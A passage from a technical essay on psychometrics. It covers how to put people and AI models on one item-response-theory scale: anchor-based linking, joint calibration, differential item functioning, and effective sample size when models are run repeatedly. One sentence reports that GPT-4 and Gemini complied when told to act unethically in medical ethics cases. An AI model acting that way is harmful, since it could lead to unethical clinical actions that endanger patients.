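An error of that size in a very easy item may hardly change anyone's chance of success. Two other methods take this into account by comparing the anchors' whole curves. Let $P_j(\theta)$ be the curve for anchor $j$ from the human calibration, and $P_j^*(\theta)$ the curve from the AI calibration after conversion with some trial values of $A$ and $B$. Haebara's method picks the $A$ and $B$ that minimise

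$$\int \sum_j \bigl[P_j(\theta) - P_j^*(\theta)\bigr]^2\, h(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

where $h(\theta)$ says how much weight each ability gets. The Stocking-Lord method minimises

$$\int \Bigl[\sum_j P_j(\theta) - \sum_j P_j^*(\theta)\Bigr]^2\, h(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

Haebara's method squares the gap between the human and AI curves for each anchor, then sums the squares. Stocking-Lord first sums the curves to get the expected number of correct anchors at each ability, then squares the gap between the two totals, so errors on different anchors can cancel. Suppose two Rasch anchors both have a human difficulty of 0, but their converted AI difficulties are −0.5 and 0.5. At θ = 0 the expected total is exactly 1 on both sides, so the Stocking-Lord discrepancy is 0, while Haebara's sum is 0.03. Cancelling is harmless if only the total scores need to agree. It is riskier when linking people and AI models,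 because an anchor that favours people can hide one that favours AI models.

The choice of $h$ also matters more than usual. Researchers often use a standard normal curve centred on the average person, which makes the two sets of curves agree best where most people are. If most of the AI models are two or three units above that average, they are in a region that gets little weight. Moving the weight upwards would help only if the human sample included enough high-ability people to estimate the curves there.

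### What good anchors need

Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, ran a large simulation of anchor designs. They linked three tests taken by three groups with different average abilities. They varied the length of the tests, the share of anchors, the number of test-takers, the chance of a lucky guess and the linking method. They then compared the linked estimates with the true values, which they had drawn themselves. True difficulties had an SD of 1. The number of test-takers made the largest difference:

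| Test-takers per group | Correlation with true difficulty | Average error in difficulty | Correlation with true discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.42 | 18.89 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 10.22 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

With 100 test-takers, the estimated difficulties are in fairly good order, but their average error is almost twice the spread of the true difficulties. This is a problem for the AI side of a joint scale, since few studies have 500 distinct AI models. Weber and colleagues used the two- and three-parameter models throughout, and the Rasch model would need fewer test-takers because it doesn't estimate discriminations.

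They conclude that the choice of linking method matters little. That is fair for rankings, since the correlation between true and estimated ability was 0.81 for mean/sigma and 0.88 for Haebara. But the root-mean-square error in ability was 23.06 for mean/sigma, 7.06 for mean/mean, 3.09 for Stocking-Lord and 1.20 for Haebara. These averages include the samples of 25 and 50, so the gap is probably there because a few wildly wrong difficulty estimates can badly distort mean/sigma. With a small set of AI models, that seems a good reason to prefer a curve method (Stocking-Lord or Haebara).

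Using more anchors reduces the damage any one of them can do. Weber and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, with 45 unshared items, in which sets of 10 to 30 anchors worked well and a set of five did not. They also cite an older rule of thumb of 20 anchors or a fifth of the test, whichever is larger. In their own simulation, the typical error in ability fell from 24.98 when 5% of the items were anchors to 2.46 at 20%, with no further gain at 25%. The 5% condition is extreme, because 5% of a 20-item test is a single anchor. The invented example above has only five anchors, which would be too few for real use even though its points fit a line perfectly.

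The anchors' difficulties also need some spread, because mean/sigma linking calculates $A$ from their standard deviations. If the anchors have nearly the same difficulty, estimation error accounts for much of each standard deviation and the estimate of $A$ is unreliable. Weber and colleagues, however, cite work suggesting that anchors near the middle of the scale give better estimates. That advice makes sense for two similar groups of students, where $A$ is close to 1 and extreme items add mostly noise. It is less convincing for people and AI models, because $A$ isn't known beforehand and the middle of one group's scale may be near the edge of the other's.

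Anchors should discriminate well in both groups. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of success are $a\theta + d$, with $d = -ab$, so difficulty is $-d/a$. An error of 0.1 in $d$ shifts the difficulty by 0.1 when $a$ = 1 and by 0.5 when $a$ = 0.2. As $a$ approaches zero, the difficulty can take almost any value. Takayama and Shimizu had this problem when they fitted the two-parameter model to AI models' results on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Of its 14,042 questions, 3,697 had an estimated discrimination of zero and therefore no defined difficulty. These included 46 of the 100 questions in abstract algebra but 5 of the 193 in high-school government and politics. Such questions can't serve as anchors, even if they discriminate well among people.

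In Weber and colleagues' simulation, each extra 0.1 of average anchor discrimination raised the correlations with the true values by only 0.01 or 0.02, and the errors in the estimated discriminations grew slightly. Removing the chance of a lucky guess helped more. The correlation with true difficulty was 0.88 without guessing and 0.76 when a test-taker had a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. Anchors that require a written answer are therefore better than multiple-choice ones, as long as researchers can grade human and model answers by the same standard.

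Near-certain success or failure in either group also ruins an anchor. If $n$ test-takers of the same known ability each have a probability $p$ of solving a Rasch item, the standard error of its difficulty is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

With 100 AI models, the standard error of an item's difficulty is 0.20 logits when half of them succeed and 0.71 when 98% do. Large standard errors are harder to avoid when the gap between people and AI models is wider. Suppose the average AI model is 6 logits above the average person and abilities vary little within each group. The best compromise is an anchor item halfway between the two averages, which about 5% of people and 95% of AI models solve. An easier anchor would provide less information about the AI models, and a harder one would provide less about people. Researchers can increase the overlap between the groups by recruiting experts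 and by including older or smaller AI models that still fail ordinary questions.

The anchors should cover the same content as the rest of the test. $B$ depends on how far AI models are ahead of people on the anchors, and that lead can vary by subject. For example, DeepSeek R1's θ on ENEM was higher in mathematics than in the human sciences, so a link based only on mathematics questions would make it look stronger than a link based only on human sciences questions would. When linking people and AI models, the anchors probably also have to match the rest of the test in the kind of thinking required. Anchors that AI models can answer from memory are a poor guide to problems that require long chains of reasoning.

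Finally, an anchor is only shared if both groups face the same task. Takayama and Shimizu compared results for 22 AI models on two public leaderboards that both use MMLU. One leaderboard scores the probability that a model gives to each answer option, and the other grades the model's written answer. The estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two, even though the models and questions had the same names. Differences between people and AI models in time limits, tools or answer format could shift $B$ in a similar way.

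### The closest tests so far

In the full anchor design, each group answers items of its own as well as the shared anchor items. No published study appears to have used this full design with people and AI models. Takayama and Shimizu list joint human-AI calibration as future work, and say it would need checks that the items measure the same thing in both groups. The evidence so far comes from simulations and from studies that use part of the design.

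*IRT Linking and Gradient Asymmetry*, a guide to the statistical package mixedsubjectsirt, compares linking methods on simulated answers from 400 people and 1,200 AI respondents to the same eight items. For the AI respondents, item discriminations are about 10% lower than for people and the log-odds of success at average ability are about 0.25 higher, with some random variation from item to item. The AI respondents have the same ability distribution as people in one condition, and a mean ability of 0.2 with an SD of 0.9 in the other.

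| AI respondents' true abilities | Linking method | $A$ | $B$ | Typical remaining gap in $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, SD 1 | Mean/mean | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Mean 0, SD 1 | Mean/sigma | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Mean 0, SD 1 | Stocking-Lord | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Mean 0.2, SD 0.9 | Mean/mean | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Mean 0.2, SD 0.9 | Mean/sigma | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Mean 0.2, SD 0.9 | Stocking-Lord | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

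The three methods agree closely, but all overestimate the average ability of the AI respondents. In the first condition, the average AI respondent is as able as the average person, but linking puts the AI average at 0.16. In the second, the true AI average is 0.2 and the linked estimate is about 0.4. The items are easier for AI respondents than for equally able people, and the linking methods count this advantage as ability. They also underestimate the spread of AI abilities, partly because the human calibration estimated the average discrimination as 1.36 instead of 1.20. Linking methods all rely on the same assumption about the anchors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a link is right.

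The last column of the table shows the differences in item difficulty that linking can't remove. $A$ and $B$ apply to every item alike, so they can't correct one item that is too hard for AI respondents and another that is too easy. In the first condition, the worst item was still about 0.4 away from its human difficulty after linking.

The package is meant to improve human item values by adding AI answers. With its older estimation method, giving the AI answers any weight made the discriminations less accurate, even after linking. The typical error rose from 0.27 with no AI answers to 0.30 at a weight of 0.05, and to more than 0.9 at a weight of 0.5. The package's newer method needs no separate linking step and avoids most of this added error, but at best it was barely more accurate than using human answers alone.

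Liu and colleagues calibrated their 20 algebra questions separately on students and on each of six AI models, but didn't link the scales. The difficulties from GPT-3.5 correlated 0.83 with the students' and typically differed from them by 1.90. Those from Llama 2 correlated −0.01 with the students' but typically differed by less, 1.37. Because the scales weren't linked, these differences depend partly on where each scale puts its zero, so they are a poor way to compare the two AI models.

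Linking would reverse their order. After mean/sigma linking, the two lists of difficulties have the same mean and the same standard deviation σ, so the typical gap depends only on their correlation $r$:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

For GPT-3.5 this is 0.58σ, and for Llama 2 it is 1.42σ. The formulas would return an $A$ and a $B$ for Llama 2 without any warning, even though its answers contain almost no information about which questions students find hard. Researchers should plot the two sets of anchor difficulties against each other before linking the scales.

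Anchors also can't make up for uninformative answers to the other items. Song and Hong describe an experiment with a questionnaire on social and emotional skills, in which the researchers fixed the parameters of 40 items at values estimated from human answers and calibrated ten more items on AI-generated answers. The ten items had an average discrimination of 5.06, compared with 1.86 when calibrated on real students' answers. The anchors put the estimates on the human scale, but the ten items had nearly identical difficulties, even though real students found some much harder to endorse than others.

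Some education researchers have come closer to the full design while trying to predict how hard new questions will be. They give the test to question-answering systems instead of people, estimate difficulties from the answers, and use linking to convert those difficulties to a human scale. Their goal is to estimate difficulty for people, with the AI systems as an inexpensive substitute for a pilot sample. Questions that are hard for an AI system for reasons that don't apply to people make those estimates less accurate, but on a joint scale the AI system's difficulties are part of what researchers want to know.

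### Using AI predictions when no items are shared

Language models can also help to join two human tests that have no items in common, by predicting how people will do rather than taking the tests themselves. For each question on either test, researchers ask several models how likely a typical member of various groups is to answer correctly. They then find the ability that best fits the predictions for each group on each test. This gives every group an ability on both scales, so researchers can apply mean/sigma linking to the groups' abilities instead of to anchor difficulties. The predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as any error affects a group's ability equally on both tests.

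A trial published in October 2025 used about 220 questions from the US medical licensing exam, with item values estimated from about 1,500 examinees. Three OpenAI models (o1, o3 and GPT-4.1) made predictions for five groups, from first-year medical students to first-year residents, and repeated each prediction 50 times. The trial split the questions into two artificial tests, but all the item values came from a single calibration, so the correct linking constants were $A$ = 1 and $B$ = 0.

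The estimate of $A$ was never off by more than 0.03. The estimate of $B$ was less reliable when one test was harder than the other. Its error reached 0.11 when the tests' average difficulty differed by 0.25, on a scale where examinees' abilities had an SD of 1, and fell below 0.05 only when the difference was 0.10 or less. This is probably because a group's estimated ability depended partly on which questions the language models were given. For example, if the models' predictions don't drop enough when the questions get harder, the same group appears more able on the harder test.

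A method like this would be attractive for linking people and AI models because it needs no anchors that suit both groups. But its estimates of $B$, the constant that measures how far apart the groups are, are worst when the tests differ in difficulty. The largest difference in difficulty in the trial was a quarter of a standard deviation, which is probably far smaller than the difference between a school exam and a set of competition problems.

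## Fitting one model to human and AI responses together

Linking two separate calibrations requires enough AI models to calibrate the items from the AI answers alone. Concurrent calibration avoids this requirement by fitting one item response model to a single table of human and AI answers. This produces one scale, so researchers don't need the linking constants $A$ and $B$.

### Stacking the answers

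The earlier anchor design has 60 exam questions for people, 60 competition problems for AI models and 15 items for both. Its combined table has one row per test-taker and 135 columns, and much of it is empty.

| Group | 60 exam questions | 15 shared items | 60 competition problems | Ability distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | answered | answered | missing | mean 0, SD 1 (fixed) |
| AI models | missing | answered | answered | mean and SD estimated |

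A missing answer doesn't count as a wrong one. If test-taker $i$ belongs to group $g$ and answered the items in the set $J_i$, the probability of those answers is

$$\int \prod_{j\in J_i} P_j(\theta)^{y_{ij}}\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr)^{1-y_{ij}}\, f_g(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

where $f_g$ is the group's ability distribution, usually a normal curve. The product covers only the items that the test-taker saw. Software multiplies these probabilities across all test-takers, then searches for the item values and the AI group's mean and SD that make the result as large as possible. This is called a multiple-group fit, because each group has its own $f_g$ while both share the item curves $P_j$.

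Fixing the human mean and SD sets the scale's zero and unit, and the shared items place the AI models relative to people. Suppose for simplicity that everyone within a group has the same ability and the items follow the Rasch model. If 50% of people and 73% of AI models solve a shared item, its difficulty is 0 and the AI models are at θ = 1. If 50% of AI models solve a competition problem, its difficulty is 1, even though no human test-taker has seen it.

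Empty cells don't bias the results when researchers decide in advance who answers which questions, but they do when test-takers choose their own. People who skip questions they expect to get wrong will look more able than they are, and the questions will look easier.

Simple pooling uses the same table but gives all the rows one ability distribution, as if people and AI models came from a single population. On short tests, this pulls the groups' ability estimates towards each other, just as a prior pulls a single θ estimate towards the prior mean. Suppose an AI model's answers alone point to θ = 2, with a standard error of 1. Under a shared distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, its EAP estimate is about 1. If AI models had their own distribution with a mean of 2, the estimate would stay at 2. Pooling would also make the competition problems look too easy, because it underestimates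 the abilities of the only test-takers who tried them.

### How one difficulty hides a disagreement

Giving each group its own ability distribution accounts for impact, a real difference in ability, but not for DIF, because the model still has one difficulty for each item, and an item's difficulty may differ between the groups.

Suppose that at θ = 0, 80% of people and 40% of AI models solve a certain item. Calibrated separately on a scale that other items have already fixed, its Rasch difficulty would be −1.39 for people and 0.41 for AI models. If everyone in the sample has θ = 0, a joint fit simply uses the overall proportion of correct answers:

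| Sample | Overall facility | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 900 people, 100 AI models | 76% | −1.15 |
| 500 people, 500 AI models | 60% | −0.41 |
| 100 people, 900 AI models | 44% | 0.24 |

The item's estimated difficulty rises by 1.4 logits as the sample changes from mostly people to mostly AI models, even though the item is the same in every row. None of the three estimates is right for either group. In the first row, the fitted model gives everyone a 76% chance of answering correctly, which is 4 percentage points too low for people and 36 too high for AI models. Most measures of fit average over test-takers, so the small error for 900 people can hide the large error for 100 AI models. Researchers also partly choose the balance of the sample, because they can run one AI model many times and count each run as a respondent.

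A multiple-group fit would give the same three difficulties, because the two groups have the same ability distribution in this example. To represent the disagreement, researchers have to let this item's difficulty differ between the groups. They also have to hold enough other items equal across the groups, because only those shared items keep the groups on one scale. They need DIF tests to decide which items should have a separate difficulty in each group.

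Under the two-parameter model, disagreement can also affect the estimated discrimination. In the next example, all people have θ = 1, all AI models have θ = 0, and every item has a true discrimination of 1 within each group.

| Item | $b$ for people | $b$ for AI models | People correct | AI models correct | Fitted $a$ | Fitted $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DIF | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 1 | 0.5 |
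| Harder for AI models | 0.5 | 1.5 | 62% | 18% | 2 | 0.75 |
| Easier for AI models | 0.5 | −0.5 | 62% | 62% | 0 | undefined |

The fitted values reproduce both groups' results exactly. However, the item that is unfairly hard for AI models looks excellent because its fitted discrimination is twice the usual value. The item that is unfairly easy for them seems to measure nothing, and a researcher might well delete it. Real groups vary in ability, so the answers within each group would pull the fitted discrimination back towards 1. That correction is weak if one group is small or its members are similar in ability.

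### When one group leads on every question

An adversarial benchmark is a set of questions written so that people succeed and AI models fail. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a metric called AdvScore to check whether such benchmarks still work as AI models improve. They fitted the two-parameter model to human and AI answers together, then took the people with above-average ability for their group and the AI models with above-average ability for theirs. The margin for question $j$ is the difference in predicted success between these two sets of skilled test-takers:

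$$\mu_j = P_j(\bar\theta_{\text{people}}) - P_j(\bar\theta_{\text{AI}}),$$

where each $\bar\theta$ is the average ability of one set. AdvScore adjusts this margin in two ways:

$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j).$$

The term $\delta_j$ measures how much the predicted chances of a correct answer vary among the ablest people, which Sung and colleagues treat as a sign that a question is ambiguous. The term $\kappa_j$ rewards discrimination. They define it using the area under the question's information curve, which equals $a_j$ in the two-parameter model, so $\kappa_j = 1-e^{-a_j}$.

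They applied the metric to four datasets. AdvQA is their own set of 182 trivia questions, which expert writers composed while watching how AI systems responded to each draft. TrickMe also contains trivia written to fool AI systems, FM2 contains factual claims to be judged true or false, and Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that usually take two steps to answer.

| Dataset | AdvScore | Average margin | Average δ | Average κ |
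|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

On the average AdvQA question, a skilled person's predicted chance of success is 17 percentage points higher than a skilled AI model's. On Bamboogle, the AI models lead by 12 points. These results are now dated, since the ten AI models are from 2020 to 2024, the most recent from the Llama 3 generation. Even within that period, the human lead on TrickMe shrank sharply, and FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022.

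The datasets also differ in their human participants. AdvQA's included eight teams of trivia experts as well as crowdworkers, while Sung and colleagues recruited only crowdworkers for Bamboogle. Some of the difference between the two margins may therefore come from the participants rather than the questions.

Using the margin to judge single questions has a more basic problem. The fit allows only positive discriminations, so every question's curve rises with ability. If skilled AI models have a higher average θ than skilled people on a dataset, the fit must predict that the AI models lead on every question in it, whether by a large or small margin.

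One Bamboogle question asks when the university where plutonium was discovered was founded. People answered it correctly 45% of the time and AI models 17% of the time, yet its AdvScore was −0.365, strongly in the AI models' favour. Sung and colleagues present cases like this as evidence that raw success rates are misleading and that their metric is more reliable. But AI models may find this question unusually hard for their ability, and an adversarial benchmark is meant to contain such questions. A fit that gives each question one curve for both groups can't show that. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that every AdvQA question had a positive score.

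The reward for discrimination may add to the problem. On a dataset where people are more able than AI models, a question that is unfairly hard for the models can look highly discriminating, like the second item in the invented example, and so be rewarded. The fit also gives people and AI models the same prior, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This simple pooling probably makes the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

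### When few people answer

In other joint fits, there is so little human data that the item values come mostly from AI models. For *AUDITA*, Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues (2026) collected 9,690 questions about audio clips, typically asking who composed a piece of music or which film a theme comes from. They tested 16 open AI models of moderate size, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The human participants came from online quiz and trivia communities. They then fitted the two-parameter model to both groups' responses together.

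| Group | Free answers: accuracy | Free answers: 95% interval for θ | Multiple choice: accuracy | Multiple choice: 95% interval for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.1% | 0.00 to 0.10 | 60.2% | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| AI models | 8.9% | −3.10 to −2.72 | 15.7% | −2.64 to −2.26 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best AI model, with 17.0% accuracy and a θ of −1.66 on free answers. On multiple choice, its accuracy was 39.2% and its θ was −1.40.

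The gap may be less well measured than its narrow intervals suggest, because the whole dataset has only 1,517 human answers. Even if each of those answers were to a different question, at least 84% of the questions would have none. The difficulty estimates for those questions depend entirely on 18 AI models, which together gave an average of about 1.6 correct responses per question on free answers, so two-parameter estimates are likely to be very imprecise. Only the minority of questions that people did answer link the two groups.

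That minority is probably not a random sample. Kabir and colleagues sorted the questions into six categories so that participants could answer the ones that suited their expertise, but the AI models had no such choice. If people mostly picked their strongest categories, the fit overstates how well they would do on the whole dataset.

The multiple-choice results raise another doubt. Guessing at random among the four options would give 25%, but the AI models averaged 15.7% and the weakest scored 4.2%. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to a systematic preference for plausible wrong options. However, when they removed the audio and left only the question and the options, accuracy fell to 1.3%. That is so far below chance that most of those failures are probably refusals or replies that the scoring couldn't match to an option. If the same happens with the audio present, the fit treats a failure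 to answer in the right form as a lack of listening ability. The human lead may well be real, but its size in θ is much less certain than the intervals suggest.

*Quantifying ethical response in LLMs for medicine* (2026) compared four language models with only three physicians on 50 branching medical ethics scenarios. According to Takayama and Shimizu, it estimated the item values from both the physicians' and the models' answers, and treated repeated runs of a model as separate simulated respondents. Ebara, Kawazoe and Seki, from the same group, had earlier built a set of 50 clinical cases in which each option has a score for each of four ethical principles. On those cases, GPT-4 and Gemini scored significantly higher than random selection on all four principles, but they also complied when told to act unethically.

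The study applied the two-parameter model to scenarios scored as right or wrong. For scores with several ordered levels it used the graded-response model, in which the chance of reaching at least level $k$ follows a two-parameter curve with its own threshold $b_k$:

$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_k)}}.$$

Here θ measures agreement with the scoring of the options rather than ability in the usual sense.

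The shared scenarios link the two groups, but three physicians have almost no influence on the item values if the language models are run many times. Suppose four language models run 25 times each, and 40 of the 100 runs and all three physicians succeed on a scenario. If every model and physician has θ = 0, the scenario's Rasch difficulty is 0.41 without the physicians and 0.33 with them. Fitting the groups together is then close to calibrating the items on AI responses alone and scoring the physicians with those values, the reverse of scoring AI models with item values fixed from human data. Three people are also far too few to test whether the scenarios work the same way in both groups, and Takayama and Shimizu caution against drawing conclusions about physicians in general.

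### Several abilities instead of one

If no single ordering of questions suits both people and AI systems, researchers can fit several abilities at once. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, did this with more than 300,000 answers from 155 quiz players and about 70 AI systems, an early joint fit on a large scale. In their model, CAIMIRA, the chance that test-taker $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

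$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_{ij}}}, \qquad x_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{5} r_{jk}\,(s_{ik}-d_{jk}).$$

Each test-taker $i$ has five skills $s_{ik}$, and each question $j$ has a difficulty $d_{jk}$ for each skill. The relevance $r_{jk}$ is the weight of skill $k$ in question $j$, and each question's five weights add up to 1. With only one skill, the weight would be 1 and the formula would be the Rasch model.

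An example with two skills shows how extra skills account for disagreement. A person has levels of 2 and 0 on the two skills, and an AI system has levels of 0 and 2. Both questions below have a difficulty of 1 on each skill.

| Question | Weight on skill 1 | Weight on skill 2 | Person's chance | AI system's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% | 60% |

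Question 1 is easier for the person and question 2 is easier for the AI system. A Rasch model fitted to this table would assign the two test-takers equal ability and the two questions equal difficulty, and would predict 50% in every cell.

CAIMIRA calculates each question's difficulties and relevances from its content, rather than estimating them separately for each question from responses alone. An existing language encoder turns the question, its answer and a Wikipedia summary of the answer into a list of numbers, and the fit learns linear formulas that convert this list into those values. Questions with similar content get similar values, and the same formulas apply whether a person or an AI system is answering. Shared questions and shared formulas therefore both link the two groups. The formulas can also assign a difficulty to a question that nobody has attempted, but that estimate is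 based only on the question's resemblance to others.

The questions came from Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question is a series of clues, typically five sentences long, that starts with the hardest clue and ends with a giveaway. Gor and colleagues turned each question into several items, the first with one clue, the next with two, and so on, making 3,042 items in all. Most players had tried only a few dozen questions, and only five had answered more than 1,500. To fill the gaps, Gor and colleagues formed 20 synthetic human respondents. Five were individual players, and the other 15 were groups of players of similar skill, with five groups each of 5, 10 and 15 players.

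When several members of a group had answered the same question, the majority decided the group's response. This can make a group more accurate than its members. If three members each have an independent 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 78% of the time. When only one member had answered a question, the group's response was that member's. A synthetic respondent therefore mixes individual and team performance, and its estimated skill isn't that of any real person.

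Gor and colleagues also backfilled the players' answers. If a player was right after two clues, they marked the player as right after three, four and five. If a player was wrong, they marked the player as wrong with fewer clues too. This makes sense in a game where clues get easier, but it turns one real answer into several entries that aren't independent, and it may make people look more consistent than they are. Gor and colleagues describe backfilling only for people, so only an AI system's record could show a success with two clues and a failure with four on the same question.

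Gor and colleagues settled on five skills because adding more barely improved predictions. They named each skill by checking which question features went with high relevance to it, so the names are interpretations.

| Skill | Typical questions | Who did well |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive recall | Indirect clues, often about fictional events, with few names | People; most AI systems struggled |
| History and events | Connections between people, places and events | Larger language models, often ahead of people |
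| Scientific facts | Concepts from a scientific field | People and large language models |
| Cultural records | Which author, artist or leader did what | Relatively easy overall |
| Complex semantics | Well-known events described in dense sentences | Search tools; systems without search or a large memory struggled |

Many of the search tools got a point if the answer appeared anywhere in the documents they returned, while people and language models had to give the answer itself. The search tools' high skill on complex semantics therefore means that they found the right page, which a language model might still have misread.

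These rankings are also dated, since the leading AI systems were GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Current models may have overtaken people on abductive recall. Even then, people did not lead uniformly in that skill, because GPT-4-Turbo matched individual players on some of the complex questions. Gor and colleagues warn that AI systems might have seen the questions in training, because they had been public since 2011.

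CAIMIRA pools the responses of about 70 AI systems and 20 synthetic human respondents in one fit. It does not give the two groups separate ability distributions or item parameters. The main analyses of CAIMIRA, AdvScore and AUDITA assume that a question's parameters are the same for both groups, but do not test this assumption, which is known as measurement invariance.

Adding skills to the model weakens that assumption but doesn't remove it. If people do better than expected on questions with indirect clues, the model can account for this with a skill that those questions require and on which people score highly. Part of what would be DIF on a single scale then becomes a difference in skill. This description is right only if the skill is real. The skill is more likely to be real if it also explains why some people do better than others on those questions, and why some AI systems do better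 than others. If it only separates people from AI systems, it renames the disagreement without explaining it.

Modeling several skills improves predictions of who will answer which question correctly, but needing more than one skill means that a joint difficulty scale fails. In the two-skill example, the questions can't be ranked by a single measure of difficulty, because the harder question for the person is not the harder one for the AI system. The same would be true of an unsolved problem and a solved one that drew on different skills.

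A single scale probably fits some subjects worse than others. Takayama and Shimizu checked this for AI models alone, using the correlations between questions on the MMLU benchmark. In high-school psychology, the largest component accounted for 64% of the variance and was almost 13 times as large as the second. In abstract algebra, it accounted for 26% and was only 1.7 times as large. Their check is exploratory, and widespread guessing on the algebra questions could produce a similar pattern. Still, the results are a reason to check whether one scale fits each subject, especially in mathematics, before adding human answers.

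## What counts as a test-taker when the test-taker is a model

Every method of linking the two scales starts from tables with one row per test-taker. The software multiplies the rows' probabilities together, which is correct only if the test-takers are independent draws from a population. Exam boards come close to this by sampling people at random from a defined group, such as the eighth-graders of one country. Each person then adds new information, and quadrupling the sample halves the error in an item's estimated difficulty.

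AI models don't fit this description well. There are few distinct models, many are variants of each other or share training data, and a second run of the same model is nearly a copy of the first. They also aren't a random sample, because a leaderboard holds whatever people chose to submit. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that the abilities of AI models may also be skewed or clustered, while most software assumes a normal distribution. They simulated results under 18,000 conditions, with item values and ability distributions based on six real benchmarks. Classical estimation tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and faster tools could give unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were far from normally distributed.

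### How many respondents are in 120 rows

Suppose researchers run six chatbots 20 times each and enter every run as a row. For a single item, let σ² be the variance of one right-or-wrong score, and let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same chatbot. The total score from $m$ runs of one chatbot has variance

$$m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho],$$

because it contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each equal to ρσ². Independent answers would give only $m\sigma^2$. Statisticians call the ratio, $1+(m-1)\rho$, the design effect. Dividing the number of rows by it gives the number of independent respondents who would be equally informative.

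If ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2, so the 120 rows carry as much information as about 7 independent respondents. A correlation that high is easy to get. For example, ρ is about 0.8 when three of the chatbots solve the item 95% of the time and the other three solve it 5% of the time.

| Runs per chatbot | Rows | Effective respondents, ρ = 0.2 | Effective respondents, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
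| 1 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 30 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 120 | 25.0 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 29.9 | 7.5 |

As the runs multiply, the effective number approaches the number of chatbots divided by ρ, and no amount of computing takes it further.

For a Rasch item that half the runs solve, the standard error would be 0.18 logits with 120 independent respondents, but it is 0.73 with 7.4. Errors of that size also distort the link constants. If the anchors' true difficulties on the AI scale have an SD of 1, the noise raises the SD of the estimates to about 1.24, and mean/sigma linking then makes $A$ about 19% too small. An AI model three units above the average anchor would appear 2.4 units above it on the human scale.

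$B$ also has a sampling error that adding anchors doesn't reduce, because the same six chatbots answer every anchor. If ability has an SD of 1 among AI models, the average of six randomly chosen models typically differs from the overall average by 0.41.

All this applies when the six chatbots stand for AI models in general. If researchers only want to know how hard an item is for those six, 20 runs of each chatbot will measure that quite well, and the chatbots' peculiarities are part of what the researchers want to measure.

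Takayama and Shimizu give each AI model one row, which records how many of its runs succeeded, so that copies aren't counted separately. They treat each row as one unit when computing the standard errors of item values. They warn that this doesn't account for dependence between related models, which could be substantial. Their data on the MMLU benchmark contain 6,544 model entries, many of them modified versions of the same few base models. When they plotted estimated ability against the average probability given to the correct answer in high-school government and politics, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band. This suggests that these models share a pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

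Even a weak correlation among models from the same family can greatly reduce the effective size of a large sample. In a hypothetical sample of 6,500 models from 50 families of 130, a correlation of 0.1 within each family would produce a design effect of 13.9, so the sample would provide about as much precision as 470 independent models. The number of leaderboard entries is therefore a poor guide to precision.

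### Running one model many times

Liu and colleagues state that 50 AI respondents produce item values similar to those from 50 undergraduates. To support this, they discuss a comparison between 150 runs of GPT-3.5 and 50 students. They checked both against difficulties from their full student sample, which had at least 99 answers to each of the 20 algebra questions.

| Respondents used for calibration | Correlation | Rank correlation | Typical error in difficulty |
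|---|---|---|---|
| 50 students | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 150 runs of GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| 50 students and 50 AI respondents | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 100 AI respondents from several models | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.78 |

GPT-3.5 ranked the questions almost as well as the 50 students did, but its typical error was more than three times as large. Mean/sigma linking would remove much of that error, reducing it to 0.58 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 for the students.

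The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The 50 students were also in the full sample, so they were partly compared with themselves, and a fresh group would probably have done worse. On the other hand, GPT-3.5 had the highest correlations of the six AI models, and in the last two rows of the table, Liu and colleagues mixed the AI models in proportions learned from the students.

Runs of a single AI model varied much less in ability than the students did, with SDs between 0.29 and 0.58. This spread may be mostly chance. If every run had the same ability and a 50% probability of answering each of 20 Rasch items correctly, chance alone would give the estimated abilities an SD of about 0.45. If all the runs are equally able, their answers contain no information about the items' discriminations.

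### Writing different students into the prompt

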